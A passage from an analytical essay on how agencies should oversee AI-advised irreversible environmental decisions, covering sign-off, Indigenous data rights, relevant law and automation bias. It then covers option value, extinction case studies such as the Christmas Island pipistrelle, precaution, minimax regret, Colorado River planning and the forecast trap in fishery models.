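*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a test of responsibility called tracing, which requires that an investigator be able to trace a system's behaviour to a person who understood it and could influence it. An official who approves a fifty-year harvest plan without knowing which discount factor it uses would fail that test.

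Johnson and Pine think that even scientists should not recommend actions, because a recommendation always reflects the values of whoever makes it. In their experience, scientists tend to put ecological concerns above social and economic ones. A recommendation from software has the same problem, since somebody chose the objectives and their weights. The decision maker should therefore sign for the objectives before the system runs and for the action afterwards. Ammar and colleagues similarly distinguish detection thresholds from decision thresholds. A scientist can set the confidence level at which camera software reports a fox, but the manager should decide how many foxes justify putting out poison.

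Researchers disagree about how much power the people affected should have. Johnson and Pine call the role of stakeholders "strictly advisory" in formal regulatory settings, whereas Williams and Brown describe adaptive management as sharing authority among them. The word "stakeholder" is often wrong for Indigenous peoples, because a nation may own the land, hold treaty rights to the fish or manage the area jointly with the state. Johnson and Pine accept that blurred roles can be productive under joint management. Where a community has such authority, its representatives should also sign, and they must be able to refuse. Under the UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples, states should seek free, prior and informed consent before approving projects that affect Indigenous lands. The declaration isn't binding in itself, but some governments have passed laws to apply it.

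Communities may also have claims over the data. Ammar and colleagues point out that Indigenous peoples and local communities often supply the biodiversity records that train AI but keep little control over them. They recommend following the CARE principles (collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics) and getting consent at every stage of the data's use. A developer would then need to know which of the AI's recommendations depend on which records, in case a community withdraws some of its data.

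Karaitiana Taiuru, an expert on Indigenous data sovereignty, calls it a form of digital colonialism when non-Indigenous developers write Indigenous values into frameworks for AI. Taiuru was responding to a study, described in Mongabay's *How can Indigenous knowledge reshape AI development?* (2026), that drew on the Navajo idea of balance and the Māori idea of guardianship to rethink AI. The same objection applies to a developer who adds a "cultural value" term to a reward function and picks its weight without the community.

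### Legal duties that already apply

Most of the relevant law governs the intervention, whether or not AI recommended it. In the United States, the National Environmental Policy Act requires an environmental impact statement for any major federal action that significantly affects the environment. The detailed rules have changed since Williams and Brown wrote their guide, but their account of how the law applies to an adaptive plan is still useful. An agency can describe later actions in its original statement, along with their likely effects and the monitoring results that would trigger them. It may then need no new analysis when it switches to one of those actions, but an action outside the range it analysed can require another review.

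If an AI system may act within limits, those limits should fall inside the range the agency has analysed. If retraining produces a better dam schedule outside that range, the agency may have to complete a new review before using it. Dam operators may also have to meet licence conditions and laws on endangered species.

Releases often need permits too. In the European Union, anyone who wants to release a genetically modified organism must submit an environmental risk assessment and obtain official consent. These rules would apply to organisms carrying a gene drive.

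#### Rules on AI

Canada has the rule that comes closest to the grid above. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* sorts government systems into four levels, from those whose effects are usually "reversible and brief" to those whose effects are usually "irreversible and perpetual". At the upper two levels, a human must make the final decision. At the highest level, the system also needs approval from the Treasury Board, a committee of ministers.

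The level comes from a questionnaire, the Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, which includes questions about reversibility and harm to ecosystems. But the tool adds up points for many kinds of risk, and the impact questions account for at most 52 of the 169 points. A system with the maximum score on those questions and no points elsewhere would reach only 31%, which puts it at Level II, where it may decide without direct human involvement. A real system would score some points elsewhere, but the calculation shows how a total can give permanent harm too little weight. The tool's instructions also say to choose the lowest-scoring option when the answer is unknown, so not knowing whether an effect is reversible lowers the score. An agency that borrows this tool for environmental interventions should let irreversibility set the level by itself, and should treat "unknown" as irreversible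 until someone shows otherwise.

The directive may also not cover a department's own decision to release a species. According to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, the directive excludes decisions that don't directly affect a client's rights, interests or privileges, although the guide encourages voluntary compliance. The directive does cover AI that helps an officer assess a permit application, even if the officer makes the decision.

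The White House budget office (OMB) issued memorandum M-25-21 in April 2025. Its strictest duties apply to "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions with a significant effect on rights or safety. An agency must test such a system before using it, have someone who did not help develop it review its impact assessment, and obtain a signature from the person accepting the risk. The definition includes critical infrastructure, and AI used with hazardous biological agents is presumed to be high-impact, but the memo doesn't mention harm to ecosystems. The strictest duties might therefore cover an AI that controls a dam but not one that recommends where to release fish.

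The Department of the Interior (2025) promised risk assessments and audits for high-impact AI systems, but its *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Use Case Inventory* currently reports no high-impact uses, so by its own classification it has none to audit. Its AI work is growing. Western Water's *Water is one of four fronts in Interior’s AI push* (2026) reports that the department is directing about $110 million over two fiscal years to data and research for a national AI programme whose subjects include water and living systems.

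An amendment to the European Union's AI Act has postponed the Act's main duties, and stand-alone high-risk systems must now comply from 2 December 2027, according to the law firm Loyens & Loeff's *Extended deadlines for high-risk AI systems*. SCL's *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI* lists critical infrastructure among the areas covered, which could include some systems that control water supplies. A tool for planning species releases does not obviously fit any of the listed areas.

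### Whether a signature is a real check

These safeguards depend on a person recognising bad advice, and experiments give reason to doubt that people will. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions from an AI that were deliberately wrong in 12 of 40 cases. Very experienced readers rated 82.3% of the mammograms correctly when the AI's suggestion was right, but only 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced readers, the share fell from 79.7% to 19.8%.

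The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI help. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra work, or when they already viewed AI favourably. An official who can approve a burn plan with one click but must write three pages to reject it faces a similar obstacle.

People also reject good advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared US Military Academy cadets with the general public. The cadets followed incorrect advice at a rate of 3.9% and the public at 9.0%, and both groups rejected correct advice more often than they followed incorrect advice. The cadets' greater resistance to bad advice did not seem to make them more willing to accept good advice. Human review can therefore cause false waits as well as let false actions through.

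Environmental officials also may not see results soon enough to learn from experience how far to trust the system. A radiologist may learn from a biopsy within days that the software was wrong, but an official who approves a species release may retire before the result is clear.

*Cybernetic and Epistemic* (2026) cites Green's 2022 argument that human oversight of government algorithms is, in practice, a rubber stamp. Sign-off can also do harm if it reassures the public about a flawed system and shifts the blame to the person who signed.

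The outcome of human review depends on how an agency designs it. *Cybernetic and Epistemic* cites an experiment by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos which found that making people decide before they see the AI's recommendation reduces over-reliance. People liked and trusted such designs less, so an agency would have to require them. This is easier with slow interventions, because a species release can nearly always wait an hour while an official writes down an independent judgement. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* adds that reviewers must know they may override the system, train on cases where it is known to be wrong, face no career penalty for overriding it, and see its confidence and limits when they decide.

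An agency can also test its review by putting known-wrong recommendations, including some to wait, into practice sessions and counting how many the reviewers catch. If they miss most of them, the agency should reduce the AI's authority or improve the review before relying on the reviewers' approval again. The critics are right about untested sign-off. Even very experienced radiologists missed more than half of the planted errors, so the other safeguards have to work when the reviewer fails. At a dam, the flow limits should be tight enough that the operator could approve any schedule within them without wiping out the fish.

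## Acting now, waiting or running a trial

A manager considering an irreversible intervention can act now, decide never to act, or wait and learn more first, perhaps by running a trial. Waiting keeps the decision open, but it has drawbacks, which can include a permanent loss. Economists have a method for weighing these drawbacks against the benefit of learning.

### Option value

Option value is the value of keeping a choice open until the decision maker knows more. The idea comes from two 1974 papers. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, addressed a complaint that studies of pollution damage treated uncertain outcomes as certain. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, considered a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forest.

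Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, gives the simplest version of the argument. Someone owns a piece of wild land and can build on it now, build later or leave it alone. Building is permanent. Nobody yet knows whether building or preserving will turn out to be worth more, but the owner will find out before the second period begins. An owner who builds now is stuck with the result, while one who waits can pick the better use after learning the facts. The option value is

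E[max(build, preserve)] − max(E[build], E[preserve])

where E is the expected value, the average of the possible results weighted by their probabilities. In the first term, the owner learns the second-period benefits and then chooses. In the second, the owner chooses once, on today's expectations. The difference can't be negative, because an owner who learns something can always ignore it. It is zero if nothing the owner might learn would change the decision.

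The result holds even if the owner isn't averse to risk. Fisher showed that the formula is equivalent to one Dixit and Pindyck had used for a firm deciding when to build a factory, so it also applies outside environmental economics.

Fisher admits that he and generations of other cost-benefit analysts replaced uncertain future benefits with their averages and left out the chance to learn. Henry showed that this leads to irreversible decisions more often than is optimal. The OECD calls the value of waiting to learn "quasi-option value". It lists uncertainty, irreversibility and an opportunity to learn as the three conditions, so waiting has no option value if no new evidence will arrive.

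### A worked example

Suppose an agency can move some of a rare bird's last wild population to an island where the species has never lived. Once the birds breed there, nobody can remove them. With probability 0.6 they thrive and do no harm, which is worth +100. With probability 0.4 they wipe out some of the island's native insects, which is worth −120. These numbers are invented, and never acting scores 0.

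Acting now is worth 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 120 = 12.

The agency could instead keep a few of the birds in a large enclosure on the island for five years. This trial costs 5 and, in the simplest case, shows for certain whether the birds are harmful. If they are safe, the agency releases them, but the benefit falls to 80 because it starts five years later and is discounted by a factor of about 0.956 a year. If they are harmful, the agency calls off the release and gets 0. The trial is therefore worth 0.6 × 80 + 0.4 × 0 − 5 = 43.

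Waiting without a trial would achieve very little. Delay also shrinks the harm, to −96, so an uninformed release in year five is worth 0.6 × 80 − 0.4 × 96 = 9.6. The trial raises this to 48 before its cost. The difference, 38.4, is the option value, and all of it comes from avoiding the harm. Subtracting the 2.4 lost to delay and the 5 spent on the trial leaves 31, the difference between running the trial (43) and releasing now (12).

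The value of information is the expected result of deciding with it minus the expected result of deciding without it. If someone could tell the agency the truth today, free of charge, the expected result would rise from 12 to 60, so that information is worth 48. Hanemann's *Information and the concept of option value* (1989) showed that option value is distinct from the value of information in the whole decision and can't exceed it. Some of the paper's conclusions need modifying when the owner can choose how much to build, rather than only whether to build.

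The trial is the best choice if p, the probability that the birds are safe, is between about 0.06 and 0.82. The expected value of acting now is 220p − 120, and that of the trial is 80p − 5. Acting now is better if p is above this range. If p is below it, the agency should drop the idea, because even the trial has a negative expected value.

#### A trial that can be wrong

Real trials make mistakes. An enclosure can show what a few birds eat, but it may not show what thousands of them would do to the island. Suppose the trial gives the right answer 80% of the time, whichever answer is true. There are four possible combinations:

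| | Result: safe | Result: harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Birds are safe (0.6) | 0.48 | 0.12 |
| Birds are harmful (0.4) | 0.08 | 0.32 |

After a "safe" result, the chance that the birds are safe rises from 60% to 86%, and the agency releases them. After a "harmful" result, the chance falls to 27%, and the agency holds back because a release would lose 48 on average. The trial is now worth 0.48 × 80 − 0.08 × 96 − 5, or about 26. That is well below the 43 that a perfectly accurate trial would be worth, but more than twice the value of acting now. In 12% of trials the agency holds back birds that are safe (a false wait), and in 8% it releases birds that are harmful (a false action). The trial is better than acting now only if its accuracy is above about 64%.

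#### A species that may not last

Waiting can also close off a choice, though the 1974 argument assumes that only building does. Let q be the chance that the wild birds die out during the five years, leaving the agency with nothing to release. If they do, the result is the same as never acting, apart from the money spent on the trial. With a perfect trial, waiting is worth 48(1 − q) − 5, which falls below 12 once q passes about 65%. With the 80% trial, the limit is about 45%. If the risk is the same each year, these limits correspond to yearly extinction risks of 19% and 11%.

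The calculation uses the same benefit for a successful release, 100, no matter how endangered the birds are. If a rescue is worth more when the birds are in greater danger, acting now beats the perfect trial at a lower q. With a benefit of 150, it does so once q passes about 35%.

Anything that lowers q makes waiting safer. Keeping enough birds in captivity to restart the population would lower q, as long as catching them doesn't endanger the rest.

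### Species that died out during the wait

The Christmas Island pipistrelle was a 3.5-gram bat that lived only on one Australian island in the Indian Ocean. *Acting fast helps avoid extinction* (Martin, Nally and colleagues, 2012) reconstructs how it went extinct.

| Date | Evidence | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 1994–1998 | Surveys reveal a marked decline | The government lists the bat as endangered in 2001 |
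| 2004 | The decline continues | A recovery plan calls for intensive monitoring and research into threats |
| 2006 | Numbers have fallen by over 80% since 1994, and researchers urge capture | The government changes the listing to critically endangered |
| January 2009 | As few as 20 bats remain, and researchers predict extinction by June | The minister seeks advice, then recommends a captive trial on a similar species |
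| 28 June 2009 | An expert group recommends capture | The government approves it on 1 July |
| August 2009 | Searchers find one bat and can't catch it, and detectors record the last call on 26 August | The minister announces in September that the rescue has failed |

Woinarski, Garnett and colleagues (2017), in *The contribution of policy, law, management, research, and advocacy failings*, date the first appeal for captive breeding to 2008 rather than 2006. Even if 2008 is correct, approval came too late. The paper also reports that the 2004 plan had no provision for captive breeding. The monitoring recorded the decline very well, but according to the paper, no result would automatically have triggered a rescue.

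The trial on a similar bat could have provided almost no useful information. People had known how to keep related bats for more than 40 years, so there was little left to learn from it, and the results would probably have come after the species was gone. Even a bad result would not have justified leaving the last bats in the wild, where researchers expected them to die within months. Research into the cause of the decline was more useful, because a later release would need a safe place, but the government could have captured bats during that research.

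Captive breeding might still have failed. Martin and colleagues accept that the extinction may have been unavoidable, while Woinarski and colleagues think it was probably preventable. Martin and colleagues point out that in 2006 the government could have openly given up on the bat and spent the money on other species. That would have been defensible. Instead, the government put off the decision, and it lost the bat without freeing the money.

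#### The po'ouli

The po'ouli was a small forest bird on the Hawaiian island of Maui. Surveys in 1994 and 1995 found six birds, and by 1998 researchers knew of only three, each living alone in its own part of the forest. *Decision analysis to guide recovery of the po'ouli* (VanderWerf, Groombridge and colleagues, 2006) reports that the agencies published a list of options in 1999. In April 2002 a team carried a female into a male's territory, but she went home the following day.

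A working group then compared seven options by estimating the chance of each step towards getting eggs. For moving the birds into captivity, the median estimates were 0.9 for surviving the move, 0.73 for living until the breeding season, 0.25 for forming a pair, 0.25 for breeding and 0.75 for nesting successfully. Multiplied together, these give about 3%, compared with zero for leaving the birds alone.

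Nearly every member had given the same probability for breeding as for forming a pair, and VanderWerf and colleagues later thought that the two might have been a single step. If members had counted the same obstacle twice, the chance was about 12%, not 3%. Captivity still ranks first either way, but an agency might fund a 12% chance and not a 3% one.

The agencies decided to take the birds into captivity, and a team caught the first on 9 September 2004. It died on 26 November, probably of old age. Nobody had seen the other two since the previous winter, and Martin and colleagues count the species as extinct. VanderWerf and colleagues consider the 2002 attempt reasonable given what people knew in 1999, but they suspect that fear of blame made managers reluctant to take bolder action. Managers are more likely to be blamed when a bird dies in captivity than when one disappears in the forest.

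#### What earlier action achieved

Managers had kept a captive population of the orange-bellied parrot, another Australian species, since 1986. In March 2010 an analysis showed that the species was likely to die out in the wild within three to five years. Its recovery team began urgent work within a day and took 21 more young birds into captivity during the next breeding season. The release of 264 captive-bred birds at one site between 1994 and 2006 had failed to establish a population, but managers still had options because they held about 170 captive birds.

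Early capture doesn't always work. VanderWerf and colleagues cite the Sumatran rhino. A 1987 analysis favoured captive breeding, but the programme never became viable, and poaching and habitat loss continued. Like the well-known harmful releases, these are famous cases, so they can't show how often waiting ends in a loss, but they do show that managers can monitor a species closely until it is gone. *Minimizing extinction risk in the face of uncertainty* (Paxton, 2022) describes an expert comparison of options for endangered forest birds on Kauai, another Hawaiian island. The comparison favoured starting a captive population while also trying to stabilise the wild one, despite uncertainty about whether either would succeed.

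### When the choice comes round every year

Many managers must decide repeatedly whether to intervene. *Intervene or wait?* (Bach, Minderman and colleagues, 2022) simulates a protected animal that eats farmers' crops. The farmers cull it, and a manager can make culling more or less expensive at each of 20 time steps. The manager wants a population of 2,000 animals, but without management the farmers would wipe them out.

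A manager who reset the cost at every step lost the population in 15% of runs. A second manager left the cost alone whenever the latest count was within a set range of the target. If that range was wider than 20% either side, this manager lost the population in over 90% of runs. A third left the cost alone only if the latest count was within the range and a straight line through the last two counts put the next one within it too. This manager did at least as well as the first, even with a range of up to 80% either side, and skipped up to 40% of the interventions.

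The second manager failed because a falling population can pass through the target range on its way down. Suppose the range is 1,400 to 2,600, and the counts are 3,000 and then 2,100. The latest count is within the range, so the manager leaves culling cheap. But if the population falls by the same amount again, the next count would be 1,200, so the manager needs to act now.

Waiting helped most when money was short. With a 20% smaller budget, constant intervention lost the population in 76% of runs. The third manager lost it in 7% of runs if each step of waiting added 30% to the next budget, but in 71% if waiting added nothing. Nearly all the improvement came from the saved money, which an agency would not have if it had to return its unspent budget each year.

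Managers in the simulation also had perfect counts. Bach and colleagues expect counting errors to hurt the third approach more than constant intervention, because such errors distort the trend as well as the latest figure. The effects of each decision appeared at the next step, so these results don't carry over directly to a system with a ten-year delay.

#### When to stop

A manager also has to decide when to stop intervening. Keller, Counihan and colleagues (2025), in *The transition from resistance to acceptance*, studied this question for the European green crab, an invasive species that damages shellfish and habitats on the Pacific coast of North America. Trapping reduces the number of crabs in an estuary, but ocean currents bring in larvae from elsewhere. Keller and colleagues modeled the problem as a Markov decision process in which the state is the density of crabs, the action is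 the amount of trapping, and the reward falls as ecological damage and trapping costs rise.

When few larvae arrived, more trapping meant fewer crabs. Once the neighbouring population was as large as the local habitat could support, trapping made little difference to the long-run number of crabs. Whether to stop trapping then depended mostly on how costs rise with effort. If every unit of trapping costs the same, the best policy can switch abruptly from maximum effort to none when the neighbouring population averages half of what the local habitat can support. If the first units are cheap and later ones expensive, some trapping remains worthwhile even when that population is ten times larger.

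The shape of the cost curve mattered more than the relation between crab numbers and damage, even though the reward gave damage a weight of 0.98 and cost a weight of only 0.02. This helps managers because an agency can learn what trapping costs in a season or two but may need many years to measure ecological damage.

Warming seas are likely to bring more larvae. For an isolated estuary, the best response to an expected increase was to trap either more or less now, depending on the damage curve. Where many larvae were already arriving, the best response was to trap less now.

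The model assumes that the manager knows the crab density, the supply of larvae and how conditions will change. Keller (2026), in *Managing a marine invasive species in a changing world*, acknowledges that the rates of growth, removal and colonisation are often unknown. Because the model treats those rates as known, it gives continued trapping no option value. A manager who suspects that the change will be permanent might reasonably keep trapping for a few years past the model's stopping point if doing so would show how many larvae arrive.

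### The precautionary principle

Laws and treaties often deal with uncertain harm through the precautionary principle, which has a weak and a strong form. The Rio Declaration of 1992 contains a weak version, under which a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against a threat of serious or irreversible damage. The strong form requires whoever proposes a risky activity to prove that it is safe. It also applies to harms that are neither serious nor irreversible, as the Cato Institute's *Paralyzing Principle* explains.

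Sunstein (2003) objects in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* that the strong form "leads in no direction at all", because every course of action, including doing nothing, creates some risk. In the bird release, the agency can't prove that releasing the birds is safe. It can't prove that leaving them where they are is safe either, since they may die out, and a five-year trial carries the same risk. The strong form therefore forbids releasing the birds, leaving them where they are and running the trial.

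Sachs (2011), in *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics*, defends the principle as a rule about who must prove safety, which gives firms a clear reason to research the risks of what they sell. This works well for a new pesticide, where the company gains from the sale and can pay for the tests. But it works badly for a rescue, because the agency that wants to catch the last bats would have to prove that capture is safe, while anyone who prefers to wait would have to prove nothing.

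Other defenders want a rule for choosing between actions. According to *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle*, Gardiner and Steel are among those who read the principle as requiring caution in certain circumstances, even where cost-benefit analysis would recommend otherwise. Such a rule can escape Sunstein's objection if it applies only above some minimum level of evidence and rejects any precaution that risks a harm as bad as the one it is meant to prevent. In a more technical dispute, Peterson argued in 2006 that the principle contradicts itself as a decision rule, while Boyer-Kassem (2017) maintains in *The Precautionary Principle Has Not Been Shown to Be Incoherent* that nobody has shown this.

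Sunstein's objection is convincing where both acting and waiting could cause a permanent loss. The improved rules avoid it by making the manager compare the two risks, a step the strong form was supposed to make unnecessary. The weak form remains useful because it can support acting as well as waiting. In 2006, the Rio wording would have supported catching some pipistrelles even though nobody knew why the species was declining.

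### What an AI adviser must report

For each irreversible intervention, an AI adviser should report the loss from acting wrongly, the loss from waiting, and what a trial could still change. The table gives all three for the bird release and for the pipistrelle in January 2009.

| | Bird release | Pipistrelle, January 2009 |
|---|---|---|
| Loss from acting wrongly | A 40% chance of permanent harm worth 120 | The bats die in captivity, perhaps months earlier than in the wild |
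| Loss from waiting | A benefit of 80 instead of 100, a trial cost of 5, and the chance that the birds die out | Probably the whole species, by June |
| What a trial could still change | A "harmful" result would stop the release | Almost nothing, because the results would come too late |

The adviser should also give the values at which its recommendation would change. For the bird release, those are a trial accuracy of 64% and, with a perfect trial, an extinction risk of 65%. An official who thinks the birds have a 70% chance of dying out within five years can then see that the agency should not wait for the trial.

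Wishful thinking can bias the estimates that go into a model. VanderWerf and colleagues suspected that one member of the po'ouli group had adjusted estimates to fit a conclusion already reached. They suggest asking people for their estimates before putting them into the model. Software can enforce this by hiding the ranking until every expert has entered their numbers. If the experts then disagree widely about the probabilities, the adviser shouldn't average them into a single answer, and the manager needs a method that relies less on those probabilities.

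Managers can also take some action while they wait for more evidence. *Optimal Learning and Management of Threatened Species* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) presents a partially observable model that divides effort between surveying a species and protecting it, and adjusts the division as evidence arrives. The paper applies the model to the Hainan gibbon, the world's rarest primate. A similar AI adviser could recommend protecting one valley while surveying the next, and could look for ways to make waiting safer. For the pipistrelle, that would have meant catching some bats in 2006, when there were still enough to catch, while continuing to look for the cause of the decline.

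## Choosing when the probabilities cannot be trusted

Experts could disagree widely about the odds in the bird release and still agree that the agency should run the trial. An adviser should therefore first check whether a disagreement about probabilities would change the recommendation. If it would, and no evidence will settle the disagreement in time, the manager can compare how each plan performs across a range of possible futures.

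### Minimax regret

Regret is the gap between what a plan yields in a given future and what the best plan for that future would have yielded. The minimax regret rule picks the plan whose largest regret is smallest.

Suppose an agency can replant a whole floodplain with native trees, replant it in stages, or leave it alone. The trees need a lot of water, so if the climate turns very dry, a full planting uses up groundwater that the existing plants need and then dies. The table gives invented scores, with the regret in brackets.

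| Plan | Wet | Somewhat drier | Very dry | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 100 (0) | 40 (5) | −80 (110) | 110 |
| Staged | 70 (30) | 45 (0) | 10 (20) | 30 |
| None | 0 (100) | 20 (25) | 30 (0) | 100 |

In the very dry future, planting nothing scores best, at 30. Full planting scores −80, so its regret is 110. Planting nothing has a regret of 100 in the wet future, where the agency misses out on a thriving forest. Staged planting has a regret of at most 30 in any future, so an agency following the rule would choose it.

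The rule ignores probabilities even when they are reliable. If climate scientists agreed on chances of 80%, 10% and 10%, full planting would have an expected value of 0.8 × 100 + 0.1 × 40 − 0.1 × 80 = 76. Staged planting would have an expected value of 61.5, which is 14.5 lower. If the two drier futures are equally likely, full planting has the higher expected value once the chance of a wet climate exceeds about 61%. An adviser can report that threshold, and the experts then need to agree only on whether the chance of a wet climate is above or below it.

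Some people prefer to pick the plan with the best worst case, which here is also staged planting. But if staged planting scored −5 in the very dry future instead of 10, this rule would favour planting nothing, whose lowest score is 0. Minimax regret would still favour staged planting, with a largest regret of 35. The worst-case rule favours inaction whenever action can go wrong, because it ignores what the agency loses by not acting.

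Under minimax regret, however, adding a bad option can change which of the other options ranks first. Suppose someone proposes sowing dryland grass, which scores 130 in the very dry future, 0 in the somewhat drier one and −150 in the wet one, where floods destroy it. Its largest regret is 250, which makes it a terrible plan by the same rule. Yet it raises the best score in the very dry future from 30 to 130, so the largest regret of staged planting rises to 120 and planting nothing, at 100, now ranks first. An adviser should therefore rerun the calculation without each option in turn and report whether the winner changes.

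### Robust decision making

An analyst can fill in a table of three futures by hand. Robust decision making tests a plan in hundreds or thousands of simulated futures, then improves the plan using the futures in which it failed. The US Bureau of Reclamation used methods of this kind to plan how to operate Lake Powell and Lake Mead after the current rules expire in 2026. They are the main reservoirs on the Colorado River, which supplies about 40 million people.

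The Bureau used to simulate a set of possible river flows and report the percentage of runs in which a reservoir fell too low. That percentage depends heavily on which flows go into the set, and hydrologists don't agree on how likely each is. The Bureau of Reclamation's *DMDU Overview and Approach* (2026), whose title stands for decision making under deep uncertainty, sets out a different procedure. With the repair step that completes robust decision making, it runs as follows:

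1. Define success as something a simulation can check. One goal was that Lake Powell stays above 3,500 feet, measured from sea level, in every month.
2. Simulate each plan in many futures. The Bureau combined 400 sequences of river flow with three starting levels for the reservoirs, which gave 1,200 futures per plan, each running from 2027 to 2060.
3. Rank the plans by robustness, which the Bureau defined as the share of futures in which a plan meets the goal.
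4. Find the conditions under which each plan fails. A machine learning algorithm searched for the flow statistic, and the value of it, that best separated successes from failures.
5. Change the plan to cope with those conditions, and test it again.

One plan, Supply Driven, bases releases from Lake Powell mainly on the river's average flow over three years. The algorithm's search for failures found that this plan is likely to let the lake fall below 3,500 feet if the river's flow averages less than 11.9 million acre-feet a year in any ten-year drought. (An acre-foot is about 1,233 cubic metres.) Flow in the driest ten years on record, 2012 to 2021, averaged 11.8 million, so the plan would probably fail if those conditions returned. This finding is useful because people can accept it without agreeing on the odds of a drought.

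The dividing line is approximate. The Bureau placed it where about one in ten of the futures on the safe side still failed. It also tested one flow statistic at a time to keep the results easy to read, which could hide failures that occur only when two conditions combine, such as a moderate drought that starts when the lakes are already low.

Repairing a plan usually makes it worse in some other respect. Larger cuts in deliveries keep more water in the lakes but leave farms and cities with less. Supply Driven allows cuts of up to 2.1 million acre-feet a year below Lake Mead, and the modelled version of the plan that the government preferred in July 2026 allows up to 3.6 million. Both figures include assumed cuts to Mexico. The Bureau of Reclamation's *Post-2026 Operational Guidelines and Strategies for Lake Powell and Lake Mead* (2026), the final environmental study, warns that in critically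 dry futures even unprecedented cuts may not stabilise the reservoirs. A search for a robust plan can therefore fail to find one, which is still useful because the manager then knows to look for other kinds of action.

According to the final study, earlier planning was also at fault for relying on probabilities that "did not convey the actual risks facing the system". This is the agency's judgement of its own past work, and nobody has managed the river both with and without those probabilities to compare the results.

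### Adaptive pathways and triggers

A manager can commit to only the first action and decide in advance what would justify the next one, rather than choose one plan for thirty years. This approach is called dynamic adaptive policy pathways. To build the pathways, an analyst works out the conditions under which each action would stop meeting the goals, lists the actions that could replace it, and maps the possible sequences. The manager then starts with an action that leaves good successors available, which preserves option value, and sets a trigger for each switch.

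Staged planting can become a pathway of this kind. The agency might plant a third of the floodplain now, then in year ten continue if the groundwater is still above a set level and stop if it isn't.

A trigger must leave enough time for the next action to work. In the fishery from the first section, the stock can't recover if it falls below 40,000 tonnes, and it may be losing 10,000 tonnes a year. If confirming a decline takes one year and changing the catch limit takes another, the trigger must be at least 40,000 + 2 × 10,000 = 60,000 tonnes. If surveys can overestimate the stock by 20%, a survey may show 72,000 tonnes when the true stock is 60,000, so the trigger should be 72,000. A higher trigger also produces more false alarms, in which the fleet gives up catch unnecessarily.

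The seven Colorado River states failed to agree on long-term rules, so the government adopted a framework that runs until 2036, with detailed guidelines that it expects to renew every two years. The framework limits yearly releases from Lake Powell to between 5 and 12 million acre-feet and includes these triggers:

| Trigger | Response | Physical limit |
|---|---|---|
| Projected level of Lake Powell below 3,525 feet | Extra releases from reservoirs upstream, in the modelled version | Glen Canyon Dam can't generate power below 3,490 feet |
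| Projected level of Lake Powell below 3,500 feet | Consultation on further action | The same |
| Projected level of Lake Mead below 1,000 feet | Consultation on further cuts to Arizona, California and Nevada | Hoover Dam can't generate power below 950 feet |

Using projected levels gives earlier warning, but it makes the triggers depend on a forecast. A bigger weakness is that two of the three triggers lead only to a consultation. The Christmas Island pipistrelle died out during a series of consultations. The government can still impose cuts on the river, but it hasn't committed to a specific action at 3,500 feet.

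The framework also starts late. A trigger is most useful while the system is still far from its limits, and the Colorado no longer has much margin. Both lakes had reached record lows in the few weeks before the government signed the framework on 21 August 2026, according to the U.S. Department of the Interior's *Interior Department Finalizes Plans for 2027-2028 Colorado River Operations* (2026). The goal for Lake Powell is 3,510 feet, only 20 feet above the limit for generating power, according to KSL's *Feds establish goal for Lake Powell elevations with finalized 2-year plan*. Quintero (2026) reports in *Interior sets 1.25M-acre-foot Colorado River cut for Lower Basin* that the guidelines for 2027 and 2028 cut 1.25 million acre-feet a year from Arizona, California and Nevada and require no cuts from the four states upstream.

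### The forecast trap

All of these methods need models, and choosing the ones that forecast best can lead to poor decisions. *The Forecast Trap* (Boettiger, 2022) demonstrates this with simulated fisheries.

In one simulation, a manager wants to conserve cormorants while allowing fishing for striped bass and for the herring that bass and cormorants eat. The manager can count only the cormorants and bass, and must choose a fixed level of fishing effort at the start. One model accurately forecasts both populations, including their steady decline under the policy it recommends, but that policy achieves only 38% of the attainable value. A second model overestimates the bass population and underestimates the cormorant population, yet its policy achieves nearly all of the attainable value.

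#### How a bad forecast can give a good catch limit

A simpler simulation shows why this can happen. The manager sets a yearly catch limit for a single fish stock. An earlier draft, *The Forecast Trap* (2021), gives the equations for yearly growth, where y is the stock left after fishing:

- true growth: 0.002y⁴(1 − y/10)
- the accurate model: 0.5y(1 − y/10)
- the crude model: 2y(1 − y/16)

| | Growth at a stock of 5 | Growth at a stock of 8 | Stock that grows fastest |
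|---|---|---|---|
| True system | 0.63 | 1.64 | 8 |
| Accurate model | 1.25 | 0.80 | 5 |
| Crude model | 6.88 | 8.00 | 8 |

The crude model is very wrong about how much the stock grows, but it correctly identifies the size at which the stock grows fastest. With little random variation and almost no discounting, the best policy is to keep the stock at that size and catch the surplus. The accurate model forecasts better at every stock size in the table, but a manager who followed it would fish the stock down to 5, where true growth is 38% of what it is at 8. The cormorant simulation gave the same percentage by coincidence.

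Forecast scores measure how well a model predicts next year's stock, but the catch limit depends on the stock size at which growth peaks. A model can estimate one accurately and still be far off on the other.

#### Why learning made things worse

Boettiger then let the manager learn, starting with a 99% belief in the crude model. After a single round, the manager was almost certain that the accurate model was right. In the draft's equations, if the manager leaves a stock of 8, the crude model predicts 16 the next year, the accurate model predicts 8.8, and the true system gives about 9.6. That result is roughly ten standard deviations from the crude model's forecast and just over one from the accurate model's, so one survey is enough to overturn odds of 99 to 1. From then on the manager overfishes and earns less than a manager who kept the original belief.

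The size of the loss needs checking, because the 2022 text reports that learning achieved "-58%" of the value of using the crude model alone. The value can't be negative, since the draft gives fish a fixed price and fishing no cost. The sensible reading is a loss of 58%, which leaves 42%. The draft reports 31%, and the equations give 38% for the long-run catch, so the loss is around 60% to 70% on all three figures. When the manager learned from 42 models instead of two, the printed figure was "-32%", which on the same reading is a loss of about a third.

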